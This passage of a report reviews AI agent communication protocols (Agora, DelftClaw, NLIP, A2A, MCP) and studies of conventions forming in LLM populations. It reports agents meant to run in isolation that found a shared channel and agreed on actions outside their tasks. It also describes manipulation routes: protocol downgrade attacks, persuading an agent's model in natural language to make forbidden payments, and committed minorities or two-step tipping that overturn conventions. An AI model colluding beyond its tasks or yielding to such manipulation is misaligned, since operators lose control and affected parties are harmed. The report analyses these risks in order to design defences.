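*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su et al., 2025) ran the same tasks over Agora and three other protocols. When a coordinator distributed 1,000 requests to four workers, each request took 13.1 seconds on average with Agora and 9.7 seconds with the fastest protocol, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. In another test, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and let them rejoin later. Agents using Agora then found answers at 81% of their earlier rate, the lowest of the four, compared with 99% for A2A. Because the researchers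 fixed the workflow in advance, these results probably reflect Agora's software more than the value of letting agents negotiate protocol documents.

### Do two readers of the same document behave alike?

A matching hash guarantees that two agents have the same text, but not that they understand it the same way. The document from the demonstration allows one weather service to report the day's maximum temperature and another to report the average. Language models can also write different code from the same document from one attempt to the next.

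In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, Emilov (2026) tested how much this matters. He built DelftClaw, a system in which agents exchange protocol documents directly and each agent's language model turns them into code. Its documents are stricter than Agora's. They have a fixed layout that covers the messages, their encoding and the data an agent stores between messages, and they end with worked examples. An agent adopts a document in four steps:

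1. It checks that all the required sections are there.
2. It puts the text into a standard form and calculates the hash.
3. Its language model writes code in a small subset of a programming language, without access to files, the network or other programs.
4. It runs the worked examples and adopts the document only if the code gets every one right.

If an example fails, the agents go back to plain messages. Agora's documents can include examples too, but Agora doesn't require them or limit what the generated code may do.

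Emilov wrote documents and reference programs for four protocols. The simplest, echo, returns a message with an exclamation mark added. The others handle content, payments and file transfers. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) turned these documents into code 360 times. He then ran the programs against each other and sent them both normal messages and ones designed to test their limits. All 360 passed their worked examples and behaved as the documents specified. The programs often stored their records differently, but this didn't affect communication because the records never left the agent.

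The second test was closer to Agora because the models wrote the documents themselves. They wrote 720 documents, some from scratch and some by extending an existing protocol. The model that wrote each document turned it into code twice, and a different model did so once. Between 84% and 89% of the programs passed their worked examples, depending on the model and its settings. The next table shows how often two programs from the same document behaved alike.

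| Protocol | Both programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

Agents from different developers will often run on different models, so the right-hand column matters more here. Its results are encouraging for payments but poor for file transfers, in which the receiver has to reassemble a file from several parts and check it. All three models come from the same company, and models from different companies might agree less often. Emilov also tested only two or three programs at a time, rather than a population.

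The same models made no functional errors with his own documents, which suggests that careful writing helps a great deal. But he also wrote the reference programs and the test messages, so the tests may have missed situations he didn't think of.

The worked examples can also give false confidence. In the echo document, they test only how an agent encodes a message, while the instruction to add an exclamation mark appears only in the description. Two programs can therefore pass every example and still act differently. Neither agent would fall back to plain messages, because neither would have detected a problem. A safer document would include examples of what an agent should do after receiving a message, particularly for actions it can't undo.

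### Agreeing on meanings before exchanging messages

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal way to establish what messages mean. Before two agents start working together, each lists the sets of definitions it supports, such as version 2.1 of a travel vocabulary. As in version negotiation, they then choose one that both support and keep it for the whole session.

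The agents then use the definitions to find gaps in a request. Suppose a person wants to fly from Los Angeles to New York next Tuesday. The travel vocabulary requires an airport code for the destination, but "New York" could refer to several airports. The person's agent sends a standard query about the destination, and the other agent replies with the options JFK, LaGuardia and Newark. An agent that receives a term outside the agreed definitions can reject it or ask what it means.

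Fleming and colleagues evaluated this step in a 2026 revision of their 2025 proposal. Across two datasets and two language models, using the definitions to ask for clarification improved accuracy on ambiguous requests by 13 to 72 percentage points over guessing. It added no overhead when a request was clear.

Guessing is a weak baseline, though, so it matters which part of the method helped. The agents needed the definitions for open-ended questions, but an extra round of question and answer alone was enough for requests that mostly involve filling in fields, such as a date or a destination. A rule that agents must ask before acting on an unclear request might therefore provide much of the benefit for bookings and orders, without a large shared vocabulary. But it would not help when an agent doesn't notice that a request is unclear.

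The evaluation gave the agents their definitions, so it doesn't show whether agents from different developers could agree on a set, which is the harder problem for a minimal core.

### Two related designs

Anbiaee and colleagues describe the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) as having three layers, with negotiation in a layer of its own. The lowest layer establishes the agents' identities, using identifiers that don't depend on a central authority, and encrypts their messages. In the middle layer, the agents negotiate which protocol to use, which could be Agora. The top layer covers how agents find each other, describe what they can do and carry out tasks. The agents can choose an existing message format or generate a new one. Unlike Agora, ANP doesn't name the resulting protocols by their hash, and according to Emilov it doesn't limit the code that agents generate from them or provide examples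 for checking that code.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) makes natural language the normal way to communicate instead of a fallback. The standards body Ecma International adopted it in December 2025. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026), written in part by people involved in NLIP's development, describes the design. Each message must contain some content, a general format such as "text", and a more specific format such as "English". Each side's language model translates between this text and its own system's data format, so a developer can change that format without breaking the exchange.

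An NLIP message can also include several labelled pieces of content. To arrange a taxi, two agents might label one address as the pick-up point and the other as the destination. The standard lets the parties choose the labels, so conventions can form in use on top of a very small core. But an agent that doesn't know a label may have to guess its meaning. Xing and colleagues warn that meanings can drift when messages pass between specialised fields, and recommend adding structured data and references to shared vocabularies where precision matters.

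In tests by NLIP's supporters, A2A's delay was up to 9.6 times as long as NLIP's in a customer-support workflow. When the software reused existing connections, the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 2.75, depending on the machine. These figures exclude the time language models take to read and write the messages. Agora tries to avoid that time by replacing the models with code. AG2, a popular toolkit for building agents, added support for NLIP in April 2026, but its download figures don't show how many developers use that feature.

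### Revising a document that nobody can retire

Suppose the tour agent and the weather agent want to add "stormy" to the four weather conditions. They have to publish the revised document alongside the old one and start using it, because the new text has a different hash and is therefore a new protocol.

Other agents can learn about a negotiated protocol document in several ways. In the network of 100 agents, each negotiated document went into one of the three databases. After every ten requests, one database copied its documents to the databases linked to it. An assistant could find the document in a database or on a server's list of supported protocols. An agent could also receive a message with an unfamiliar hash and download the document from the address in the message. Its language model could read the document so that the agent could use it immediately, and the agent could write code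 later if the requests became frequent.

This makes it easy for agents to switch early. An agent that adopts the new document can keep its code for the old one, so it doesn't lose its existing partners. Those partners can try the new document without agreeing to it in advance, and if they reject it, both sides can still use the old one or natural language. At the prices in the weather demonstration, negotiating a document and writing code for both sides cost about four cents, and writing code for an existing document should cost an agent less. A revision can therefore spread one pair of agents at a time, without first having to reach a critical share of them.

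However, nobody has much reason to remove the old document, so every revision adds another text for agents to consider when they look for a suitable protocol. This search already accounted for 22% of the cost in the demonstration. A hash also doesn't show that one text replaces another. Emilov's documents include a name and version number, which can help, but anyone can publish a text and call it version 2.

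Even trivial differences can split a population, because two documents that differ by one space have different hashes. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves have a similar problem. DelftClaw reduces the problem for documents by standardising the text before hashing it.

A document can also build on another by including the other document's hash. Suppose ten ordering protocols refer to the same document about delivery addresses, and someone corrects a mistake in it. All ten still refer to the uncorrected text. Someone has to revise each of them, which gives them new hashes too, and then revise any documents that refer to them. But nobody can change the meaning of an ordering protocol without its users' knowledge.

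Old documents become dangerous when they contain a security flaw. Fleming and colleagues describe a downgrade attack, which they compare to attacks on web encryption. In their example, the first version of a payment vocabulary lets someone spend the same money twice, and the second version fixes this. An attacker who can alter the opening messages removes the second version from the list, so the agents settle on the first. In Agora, an attacker might not need to alter any messages, because a sender can request the flawed document by its hash. An agent that knows about the flaw can reject that hash, but Agora has no way to inform the agents that don't.

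Fleming and colleagues would give this task to authorities that sign sets of definitions, manage their versions and publish lists of those that agents should no longer accept. Agents could also insist on a minimum version. These measures would allow a dangerous document to be retired, but they would bring back the central bodies that Agora was designed to avoid. Agents would also have to check the lists regularly, and a compromised authority could approve a harmful definition. The freedom to keep using an old document probably matters more than the ability to retire it when agents exchange weather forecasts, but it seems to matter less when they handle payments.

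An agent that retires a flawed protocol document is still vulnerable if it accepts the same request in natural language. An attacker could claim that its code had failed, continue in English, and try to persuade the other agent's language model to make a payment that the document would have ruled out. An agent that handles payments should apply the same limits to structured and natural-language messages, or use natural language for negotiation but not for payment.

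Agora's own core will need revision too, and Marro and colleagues don't set out a procedure for this. They left open, for example, whether a simple way of holding longer conversations should become part of the standard or remain in a protocol document. Replacing the hash function is more urgent, because Agora uses SHA-1 and attackers can now produce two different texts with the same SHA-1 hash. Emilov chose the same function for his prototype and writes that any real deployment must replace it.

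If some agents switched to a newer hash function and others did not, the two groups would calculate different hashes for the same document and could no longer refer to it in the same way. They could still fall back on natural language while this part of the core changed, because those messages need no hash, but both sides would need a language model. Changing the envelope would be riskier, because natural-language messages use it too. The envelope has no field for its own version, so an older agent might not be able to tell a message in a new format from a faulty one.

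## Conventions that form among language models

Agora's agents adopt a protocol document by discussing it and writing it down. Conventions can also form without discussion, when each agent notices what worked with its recent partners and repeats it. A minimal core leaves a lot to such conventions. For instance, if many hospitals' agents pool their orders, they may gradually adopt the convention that the proposer places the order, without anyone suggesting it as a general rule.

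In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied how language models form conventions. In the 1997 simulations of robots choosing widgets, the researchers programmed the agents with a learning rule, but Ashery and colleagues gave the language models only a record of their recent meetings.

### The naming game

The experiment uses the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to agree on a word. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. The main version has 24 agents and ten names. The names are single letters, so none is better than another.

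Each time an agent plays, its language model receives a text that contains:

- the rules and the payoffs;
- the ten letters, in a new random order each time;
- the agent's last five meetings, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the points it earned;
- its total score over those meetings.

The model reads a description of a two-player game and answers which letter Player 1 should pick. The description doesn't mention a population or a change of partners, and it includes no reward for agreement across the whole group. The model has to answer before giving its reasons, so that its explanation can't influence its choice.

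Ashery and colleagues ran the game with Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population consisted of copies of one model. If all ten letters are equally likely, the first pair has a one in ten chance of matching, and each agent loses 35 points on average. An agent breaks even when a third of its meetings produce a match.

With all four models, the agents ended up using the same letter every time. Three of the models did so by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had taken part in about 30 meetings by round 15.

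Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, and so did agents that could choose from all 26 letters. The larger populations needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones, which fits the 1997 simulations.

### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters became the convention far more often than others. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A, because the agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had any experience.

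But populations also favoured some letters when single agents did not. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is close enough to an even split to be chance. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. So did all 40 with Llama 3, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude. (The result for Claude is less certain, since a fair coin would split 40 runs at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.)

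The bias comes from how the agents react to mixed experience. With Llama 3.1, it develops like this:

1. In its first meeting, an agent picks Q or M about equally often.
2. In its second meeting, it almost always repeats its letter if the first meeting was a match and takes its partner's letter if it wasn't. The two letters are still about equally common.
3. In its third meeting, an agent whose first two meetings both failed treats the letters differently. If it tried M and then Q, it goes back to M 85% of the time. If it tried Q and then M, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time.

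If the model treated the letters alike, the last two figures would be the same. Averaged over all the experiences an agent could have had by then, the chance of picking M is 56%. M therefore appears in more of the successful meetings, more agents stick with it, and the small imbalance grows until everyone uses M. A version of Llama 3.1 that wasn't trained to follow instructions also developed a bias, so instruction training can't be the only cause.

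Testing a single agent's first choice would have revealed no problem, and even testing a small group may not be enough. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined eleven pairs of words with four models, including GPT-4o. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings, then used these probabilities to simulate populations instead of running a model for every meeting.

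They found that interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where there was none. The outcome also became more predictable as the population grew. With one pair of words, GPT-4o agents settled on the same word in 63% of runs in a small population and in every run in a large one. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A pilot with a few dozen agents could therefore end with either of two conventions, even though a full deployment would always end with the same one.

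The differences between models matter most when agents from different developers interact. Given the words "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", even though the individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences. Two developers could each test a large population of their own agents, see perfect coordination, and discover the mismatch only when the two populations interact. The agents would therefore need a fallback from their first contact.

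### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a population has settled on a letter, it usually keeps it. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable this choice is by adding a committed minority, a group of agents that always use the other letter. At the start, all the other agents remembered only successful meetings with the established letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch everyone to the other letter.

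| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Populations tend to choose the letter M, which is also harder to overturn in three of the four models. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even when nobody promoted M. The numbers are fairly rough because each test had ten runs, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also remembered only three meetings. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold for overturning a convention was about 25%.

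Researchers call the smallest committed minority that succeeds the critical mass. It differs from the tipping share, which is the share of users at which switching becomes worthwhile. Q and M carry the same reward, so the tipping share is 50%, but a much smaller committed minority can be enough because the other agents react to only a few recent meetings. If 5 of 24 agents are committed, then about 30% of the time at least two of an ordinary agent's last five partners will have been committed. If the agent then tries the new letter, it gives its next partner a reason to try it too.

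Language models may also take up a new word faster than the standard theory assumes. In the classical naming game, an agent that hears an unfamiliar word adds it to the words it already knows. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes how a language model can instead drop all its other words and adopt the unfamiliar one at once. The model can also fail to accept a word it already knows.

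A small critical mass makes it easier to repair a bad convention. If a fifth of the agents in a population like Claude's switched to a better rule and stuck to it, the rest would probably follow. But an attacker with the same number of agents could replace a good rule with a bad one. The designer can't assume that good conventions will be harder to overturn, because in these experiments a convention's strength came from quirks of the language model, not from the convention's quality. The experiments also didn't test whether agents move more easily to a convention that benefits them more, as the model of tipping shares predicts.

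This is a good reason to write the fallback in ordinary code rather than let agents learn it from their partners. Agents then follow it whatever their partners do, so a committed minority can't change it the way it can change a convention. Only the revision procedure should be able to change the fallback.

A committed minority can form without hostile intent. A developer creates one, perhaps without realising it, if it builds a fixed rule for joint orders into its purchasing agents. Agents also form one if they replace their language model with code for a particular protocol document and keep using that document whatever their partners prefer. A large developer could set the convention for everyone this way, even if its rule is worse than the one the other agents had been using.

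### Other models and indirect routes

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the naming game with twelve small open-weight models. The populations again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Eight models formed a convention in every run, and two did so in only some runs. The remaining two never formed one within the limit of 3,000 meetings.

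Bin Tareaf then tried committed minorities of 10% to 40%. Two models switched in at least half of the runs with a minority of 20%, two needed 30%, and three needed 40%. The other two kept their convention even against 40%. This supports the finding that the critical mass depends heavily on the model, though none of these models was as easy to switch as Llama 3 in the earlier experiment.

Small changes in an agent's instructions could also determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 agents formed one in 90% of runs when their character was described in a sentence, but never when it was described in a table. Llama 3.1 agents went from never forming a convention to always forming one when they were told to be self-interested. (This was a much smaller version of Llama 3.1 than the one in the original experiment.) Developers will write their instructions differently, so even agents that run on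 the same model may not form conventions equally well.

An attacker may also be able to get around a high threshold. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) estimated the critical mass for every pair among eight conventions, using four open models and a mathematical model of very large populations. With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move the population from one convention to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were.

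Because the thresholds are so uneven, changing a convention in two steps can be easier than changing it directly. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing rule A with rule B takes 60% of the agents, but replacing A with C takes 20% and replacing C with B takes 25%. A group that controls 25% of the agents can then get from A to B by promoting C first. Flint and colleagues found real routes of this kind, including some to conventions that no committed group could reach directly.

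However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes required a smaller total share of agents than the direct change, and these were less common than they would have been if the same thresholds had been assigned to the pairs at random. An attacker would also need to know the thresholds. Still, testing the current convention only against its most obvious rival could make it look safer than it is. A two-step route could also help a standards body replace a bad convention when it can't persuade a majority to switch directly.

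In most of these experiments, any agent can meet any other, but hospitals' agents will mostly deal with the same few suppliers. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) puts 16 agents on networks where each deals with only three neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates larger networks using probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted from four models. As the title suggests, network structure affects both how agents reach agreement and how easily others can disrupt it.

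A more serious gap is that Ashery, Flint, Bin Tareaf and their colleagues never mixed different models in one population, which Ashery and colleagues list as a task for future research. Agents from different developers could take longer to agree than copies of one model, or could settle into separate groups, and we can't tell which from these experiments. The models used are also all at least a year old, and many are small, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to today's strongest models.

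### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models are trained on a great deal of research on coordination, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may simply be reproducing it. They gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success, and how it would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the players would all settle on one choice.

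They also object that the experiment's code keeps only the last matched word after a success, which makes another match on that word more likely. They therefore consider it trivial that agents keep using it.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that agreement within a pair doesn't explain agreement across a population. When they asked the models whether they were playing against one player or many, the models always answered "one". The usual advice for two players is to stick with the first choice that works. If the agents had followed this rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would have stayed divided. Following it would also have prevented committed minorities from overturning established conventions, but such minorities did overturn them.

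This makes it unlikely that the models were just reproducing a result from their training data. They may still have learned more general habits from it, such as copying a partner after a failure. In Bin Tareaf's tests, a model's ability to name the experiment didn't predict how it behaved, which also counts against simple recall.

However, Bin Tareaf found that shared preferences can look like learning. Six of the small models met the test for a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest possible point. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and in the five cases with a full record, the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 meetings. When each agent got the list in its own order, these five models needed between 75 and 129 meetings. They still all settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for the name itself, not for its place in the list.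 Another model took at least 14 times as long as before and failed to agree in one run out of three.

The original experiment avoided the problem with the list by shuffling the letters for every agent at every meeting. The test with Q and M also started from letters that the agents chose about equally often. So shared preferences of the kind Bin Tareaf found can't explain all of the original experiment's results.

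For someone designing a core, it may not matter much whether agents agree because of shared training data or because they learn from each other. Shared preferences can help language models settle on the same choice without communicating, as the clock at Grand Central Station did for Schelling's students. Relying on them becomes a problem when agents with different training have different preferences, or when a new situation has no obvious answer. The core could include an ordered list of extensions and require two agents to use the first one they both support. They would then have the same starting point whatever models they run on.

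### When agents have something to gain from defecting

The naming game is an easy test because agents score the same whichever letter they agree on, and they lose only points when they mismatch. Real purchasing agents may disagree about who should pay for delivery, for example, and a mismatch could leave a hospital without gloves. The naming game also has no fallback. A useful experiment would add a third option that earns a modest number of points whatever the partner does, and test whether agents still form a convention or keep choosing the safe option.

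Bin Tareaf tested games with more conflict. In one, the same two agents play a prisoner's dilemma ten times. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. People typically cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds. Of the twelve models, ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and two in at most 7%.

Simple changes to the prompt sharply reduced high rates of cooperation. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced the rate for one model, Qwen3-14B, by 58 percentage points. Asking a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, to reason step by step before answering reduced its rate by 99 points, and telling it to be self-interested eliminated cooperation. This is worrying for agents that act for companies, because their developers will often tell them to reason carefully and to look after the company's interests.

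In the second game, four agents each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool adds 0.4 points to every agent's total, so an agent that contributes a point loses a net 0.6 points, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. People tend to contribute about half of their points at first and much less by the tenth round.

Eight of the eleven models with enough data also started by contributing about half. Contributions then rose in seven of the eleven, stayed the same in three and fell in one, whereas people's contributions fell. With Gemma 2, they rose from 50% to 99%, which looks like a norm of full cooperation forming in use. With Qwen3-32B, the largest of the models, they fell from 15% to zero.

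Bin Tareaf then let the agents punish each other by spending one point to take three from another agent. Punishment tends to raise contributions in human groups, but it clearly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by 53% of what the agents had received. Contributions generally fell more in models that spent more on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

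Ashery and colleagues saw a hint of the same behaviour even in the naming game. Some agents treated their partner as an opponent and deliberately took a loss to reduce the partner's score.

These results make it risky for a core to rely on agents to punish rule-breakers. But Bin Tareaf regards only the formation of conventions as a robust finding and treats the results on cooperation as exploratory. The groups were small, each consisted of copies of one model, and stronger models may behave differently. We can't take cooperation among language models for granted, but we don't know from this evidence how often it would fail among the agents that companies use today.

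Cooperation among agents isn't always desirable either. Flint and colleagues mention a case in which agents that were meant to run in isolation found a channel they could all use. Within hours they had formed conventions for communicating and coordinating, and within days they had agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. Conventions that work well for the agents can still harm people who have no part in them. The naming game doesn't measure such harm, only whether the agents agree. A core that leaves agents free to form their own conventions therefore also needs some prohibitions that apply whatever the agents agree on, such as a ban on entering systems without the owner's permission.

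## A2A and MCP, and how a revised core spreads

The agents in the naming game had to find a shared convention by trial and error. Commercial agents usually start with more in common, because their developers build them on published protocols. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools such as databases and calendars. A hospital's purchasing agent might use MCP to check how many gloves are left, then use A2A to order more from a supplier's agent.

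Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and Google released A2A in April 2025. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies set up in December 2025 as a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. In 2026, the maintainers of each protocol changed its core in ways that older software can't handle.

On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, permanently retired its old protocol and ran only on TCP/IP from then on. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes this switch in a comparison of internet and agent protocols. Nobody could switch all users of A2A or MCP to a new version in a single day, because many independent organisations run the software. A new version has to spread from one developer to the next while old agents stay in service.

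### Four objects and several ways to send them

A2A assumes that agents can't see each other's tools, memory or plans. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces what they share to four objects:

| Object | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | An agent's skills, addresses, protocol versions and login requirements | The supplier's agent sells medical supplies |
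| Message | Text, files or structured data | "500 boxes of gloves, delivered on Tuesday" |
| Task | A piece of work with an identifier and a state | Order 17, in progress |
| Artifact | The result of a task | An order confirmation |

The agent that makes a request is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server. An order works like this:

1. The hospital's agent downloads the card from a fixed address on the supplier's website.
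2. It sends a message with the order.
3. The supplier's agent answers directly or creates a task. It can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation.
4. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
5. If the task succeeds, the supplier's agent returns an artifact.

An agent could comply with FIPA's language without supporting "refuse" or "failure". A2A includes "rejected" and "failed" as states in its core, so every agent has to understand them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also defines errors for specific problems, such as a file type the server can't read or a task it can no longer cancel.

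The core is less strict about how messages travel. A server can offer any of three standard methods, and the client uses the first one listed on the server's card that it supports. If the supplier's agent offers only one method and the hospital's agent supports only a different one, they can't communicate, even though both seem to comply with A2A. FIPA instead required a single method, which later proved unsuitable for many users.

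### Extensions that stay off until a client asks for them

Anyone can write an A2A extension. Its name is a web address, which should lead to a document that defines it. Google's *A2A Extensions* gives the example of Twilio, whose extension lets an agent announce how quickly it responds. A voice agent can use this to choose a partner fast enough for a conversation.

According to A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*, agents activate an extension in four steps:

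1. The server lists the extensions it supports on its card.
2. The client names the ones it wants in a header on each request. All others stay off.
3. The server activates the ones it supports and can ignore the rest.
4. The reply should list the extensions that the server activated.

An agent that supports no extensions can therefore still use the core, which is the fallback. But ignoring an extension is safe only if the request means the same without it. Suppose two hospitals pool an order for gloves and use an extension that splits the delivery between their addresses. A supplier's agent that doesn't support the extension can ignore it and ship all the gloves to one address. The agent's reply should show that it ignored the extension, but by then the supplier may have accepted the order.

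The hospital's agent can avoid the problem by checking the card before it orders. It can't avoid the problem through the request itself, because the header only lists the extensions a client wants and has no way to mark one as essential.

Extensions also can't add fields to core objects such as tasks, remove required fields, or add values to fixed lists such as the task states. Extra information goes into a separate metadata field. For example, an agent generating an image can leave the task's state as "working" and add "generating-image" to the metadata. Clients that support the extension can read this detail, and all clients can still see that the task is in progress.

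A new version of an extension needs a new address if it breaks existing software. When a client asks for version 2 and the server supports only version 1, the server should carry on without the extension and must not substitute version 1. A2A Protocol's *Extensions*, an earlier edition of the rules, explains that the client wrote its request for the version it named.

This would have prevented the confusion over FIPA's "cancel", which kept its name when its meaning changed. But unlike Agora's hash, a web address doesn't depend on the text it leads to, so an author who edits a definition without changing its address can cause the same confusion.

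### How an extension enters the core

A minimal core should be able to absorb conventions that have proved useful, and A2A has a procedure for this. A2A Protocol's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* describes it as follows:

1. Anyone can propose an extension by explaining what it is for and why the core isn't enough.
2. If one of A2A's maintainers agrees to sponsor it, it becomes an experimental extension under the project's name.
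3. It can become official once it has documentation, evidence of adoption or interest, people committed to maintaining it, and at least one implementation good enough for real use. A2A's technical steering committee votes on this.
4. The committee can later vote to make it part of the core, using the same process as for any other change to the specification.

At least half of the committee's voting members must attend, and a majority of those present decides. If the committee had 12 voting members, six could hold a vote and four of them could approve a change that every A2A agent would eventually have to support.

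The procedure lets the committee see an extension in use before making it compulsory, which FIPA's committees often couldn't do for their message types. But it requires only one implementation, and Emilov's tests showed that programs written from the same document can behave differently. Requiring two independent implementations that work together would catch some of these differences before they reached the core.

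Official status alone doesn't spread an extension either. Most developers use a software development kit, a ready-made library that handles the protocol. Each kit's maintainers decide which extensions to include, and any they include must be off by default. Many extensions will therefore remain optional indefinitely, as predicted in the governance document.

### When an extension is required

A server can mark an extension as required on its card. If a client doesn't activate the extension, the server has to refuse the request with an error. This makes sense for security. For instance, a supplier might accept only digitally signed orders, because otherwise anyone could order in a hospital's name.

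But a required extension takes away the fallback, because an agent that supports everything in A2A's core still can't order from this supplier without it. If ten suppliers each required a different signature extension, a hospital's agent would need all ten to order from all of them. Each supplier would in effect have its own protocol, even though every agent complied with A2A.

In the model of tipping shares, if the fallback loses its value, a larger share of agents must support a new convention before switching to it is worthwhile. A supplier that makes a good extension compulsory too early can therefore slow its adoption and lose customers.

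A small supplier that required its own extension would risk losing customers. A large one might require it anyway if its customers have nowhere else to go, and they would then have to adopt it even if a better one existed. According to A2A's documentation, developers should require an extension only if it is fundamental to the agent's function and security, but the developer of each server decides whether it is.

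Some products already make such refusals easy to set up. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a filter that rejects any request without the listed extensions, before it checks policies or payments. There is a real risk of a split, but it is hard to estimate because it is unclear how many companies use filters like this. The core could limit the risk by including one standard signature method, which would remove the most common legitimate reason for requiring an extension.

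### From version 0.3 to version 1.0

A2A's specification reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. Software for the previous version, 0.3, couldn't read the new formats. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, lists the changes. These are some of them:

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's address on its card | A single "url" field | A list of addresses, each with a protocol version |
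| The command to send a message | message/send | SendMessage |
| The state of a task in progress | working | TASK_STATE_WORKING |
| The type of content in a message | A label called "kind" | The name of the field that holds the content |

None of these changes affects what a supplier should do with an order. Old and new agents mean the same thing but write it differently, so a program can translate between them. That makes these revisions much easier than changing a behaviour rule. If version 0.3 had required the proposer to place a joint order and version 1.0 had required the larger buyer to do it, translating messages between old and new agents would not have resolved the conflict.

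A client has to state its version in a header on every request. If the header is missing, the server must assume version 0.3, because clients for that version don't have to send one. Old clients therefore need no changes, but the server treats a new client as an old one if its developer forgets the header. Clix, whose service accepts both versions, applies the same rule.

The server must then follow the version the client asked for or return an error. In the specification's example, a client asks for version 0.5, and the server replies that it doesn't support this version and lists the one it does. The client learns that the server has not processed the request and which version to try next. FIPA's "not-understood" reliably conveyed only the first of these.

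#### The six pairings

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, tests how old and new agents get on. The test uses a simple agent that always replies with the same greeting. It pairs two clients with three servers, one of which supports both versions:

| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Works |
| 0.3 | 1.0 only | Fails |
| 0.3 | Both versions | Works, because the server translates |
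| 1.0 | 0.3 | Works, because the client translates |
| 1.0 | 1.0 only | Works |
| 1.0 | Both versions | Works |

In the test's only failure, the old client downloads the server's card, looks for the "url" field, doesn't find it, and stops before sending a message. This happens earlier than the version rules would suggest. Ghumare expects an old client to receive a version error from a server that supports only 1.0.

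The version rules can't help in this case, because the client has to read the card before it can use them, and the card's format also changed. (A client that already has the server's address from an older card could still reach the version check.) Agora's message envelope has a similar weakness, since it has no field for its own version. The part of a core that agents use to find a common version should change as rarely as possible, and old agents should still be able to read new versions of it.

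A2A's maintainers solved the problem for servers that support both versions. Those servers' cards include the old fields alongside the new ones, so clients of either version can read them. But the operator has to list both versions on the card and switch on a setting in the kit that is off by default. A supplier that upgrades its agent and changes nothing else will lock out every hospital that still uses version 0.3.

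It would have been safer to leave the old version on until the operator switched it off. Operators tend to forget such settings, and old versions can then stay in service long after someone finds a security flaw in them, but for a change that mostly renames things, locking out old clients seems the greater risk.

The test covers only one greeting and the official Python kits, so it doesn't show whether the translation also works for files, cancelled tasks or long jobs. Agents that don't use an official kit have no translator unless their developers write one.

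#### Who can upgrade first

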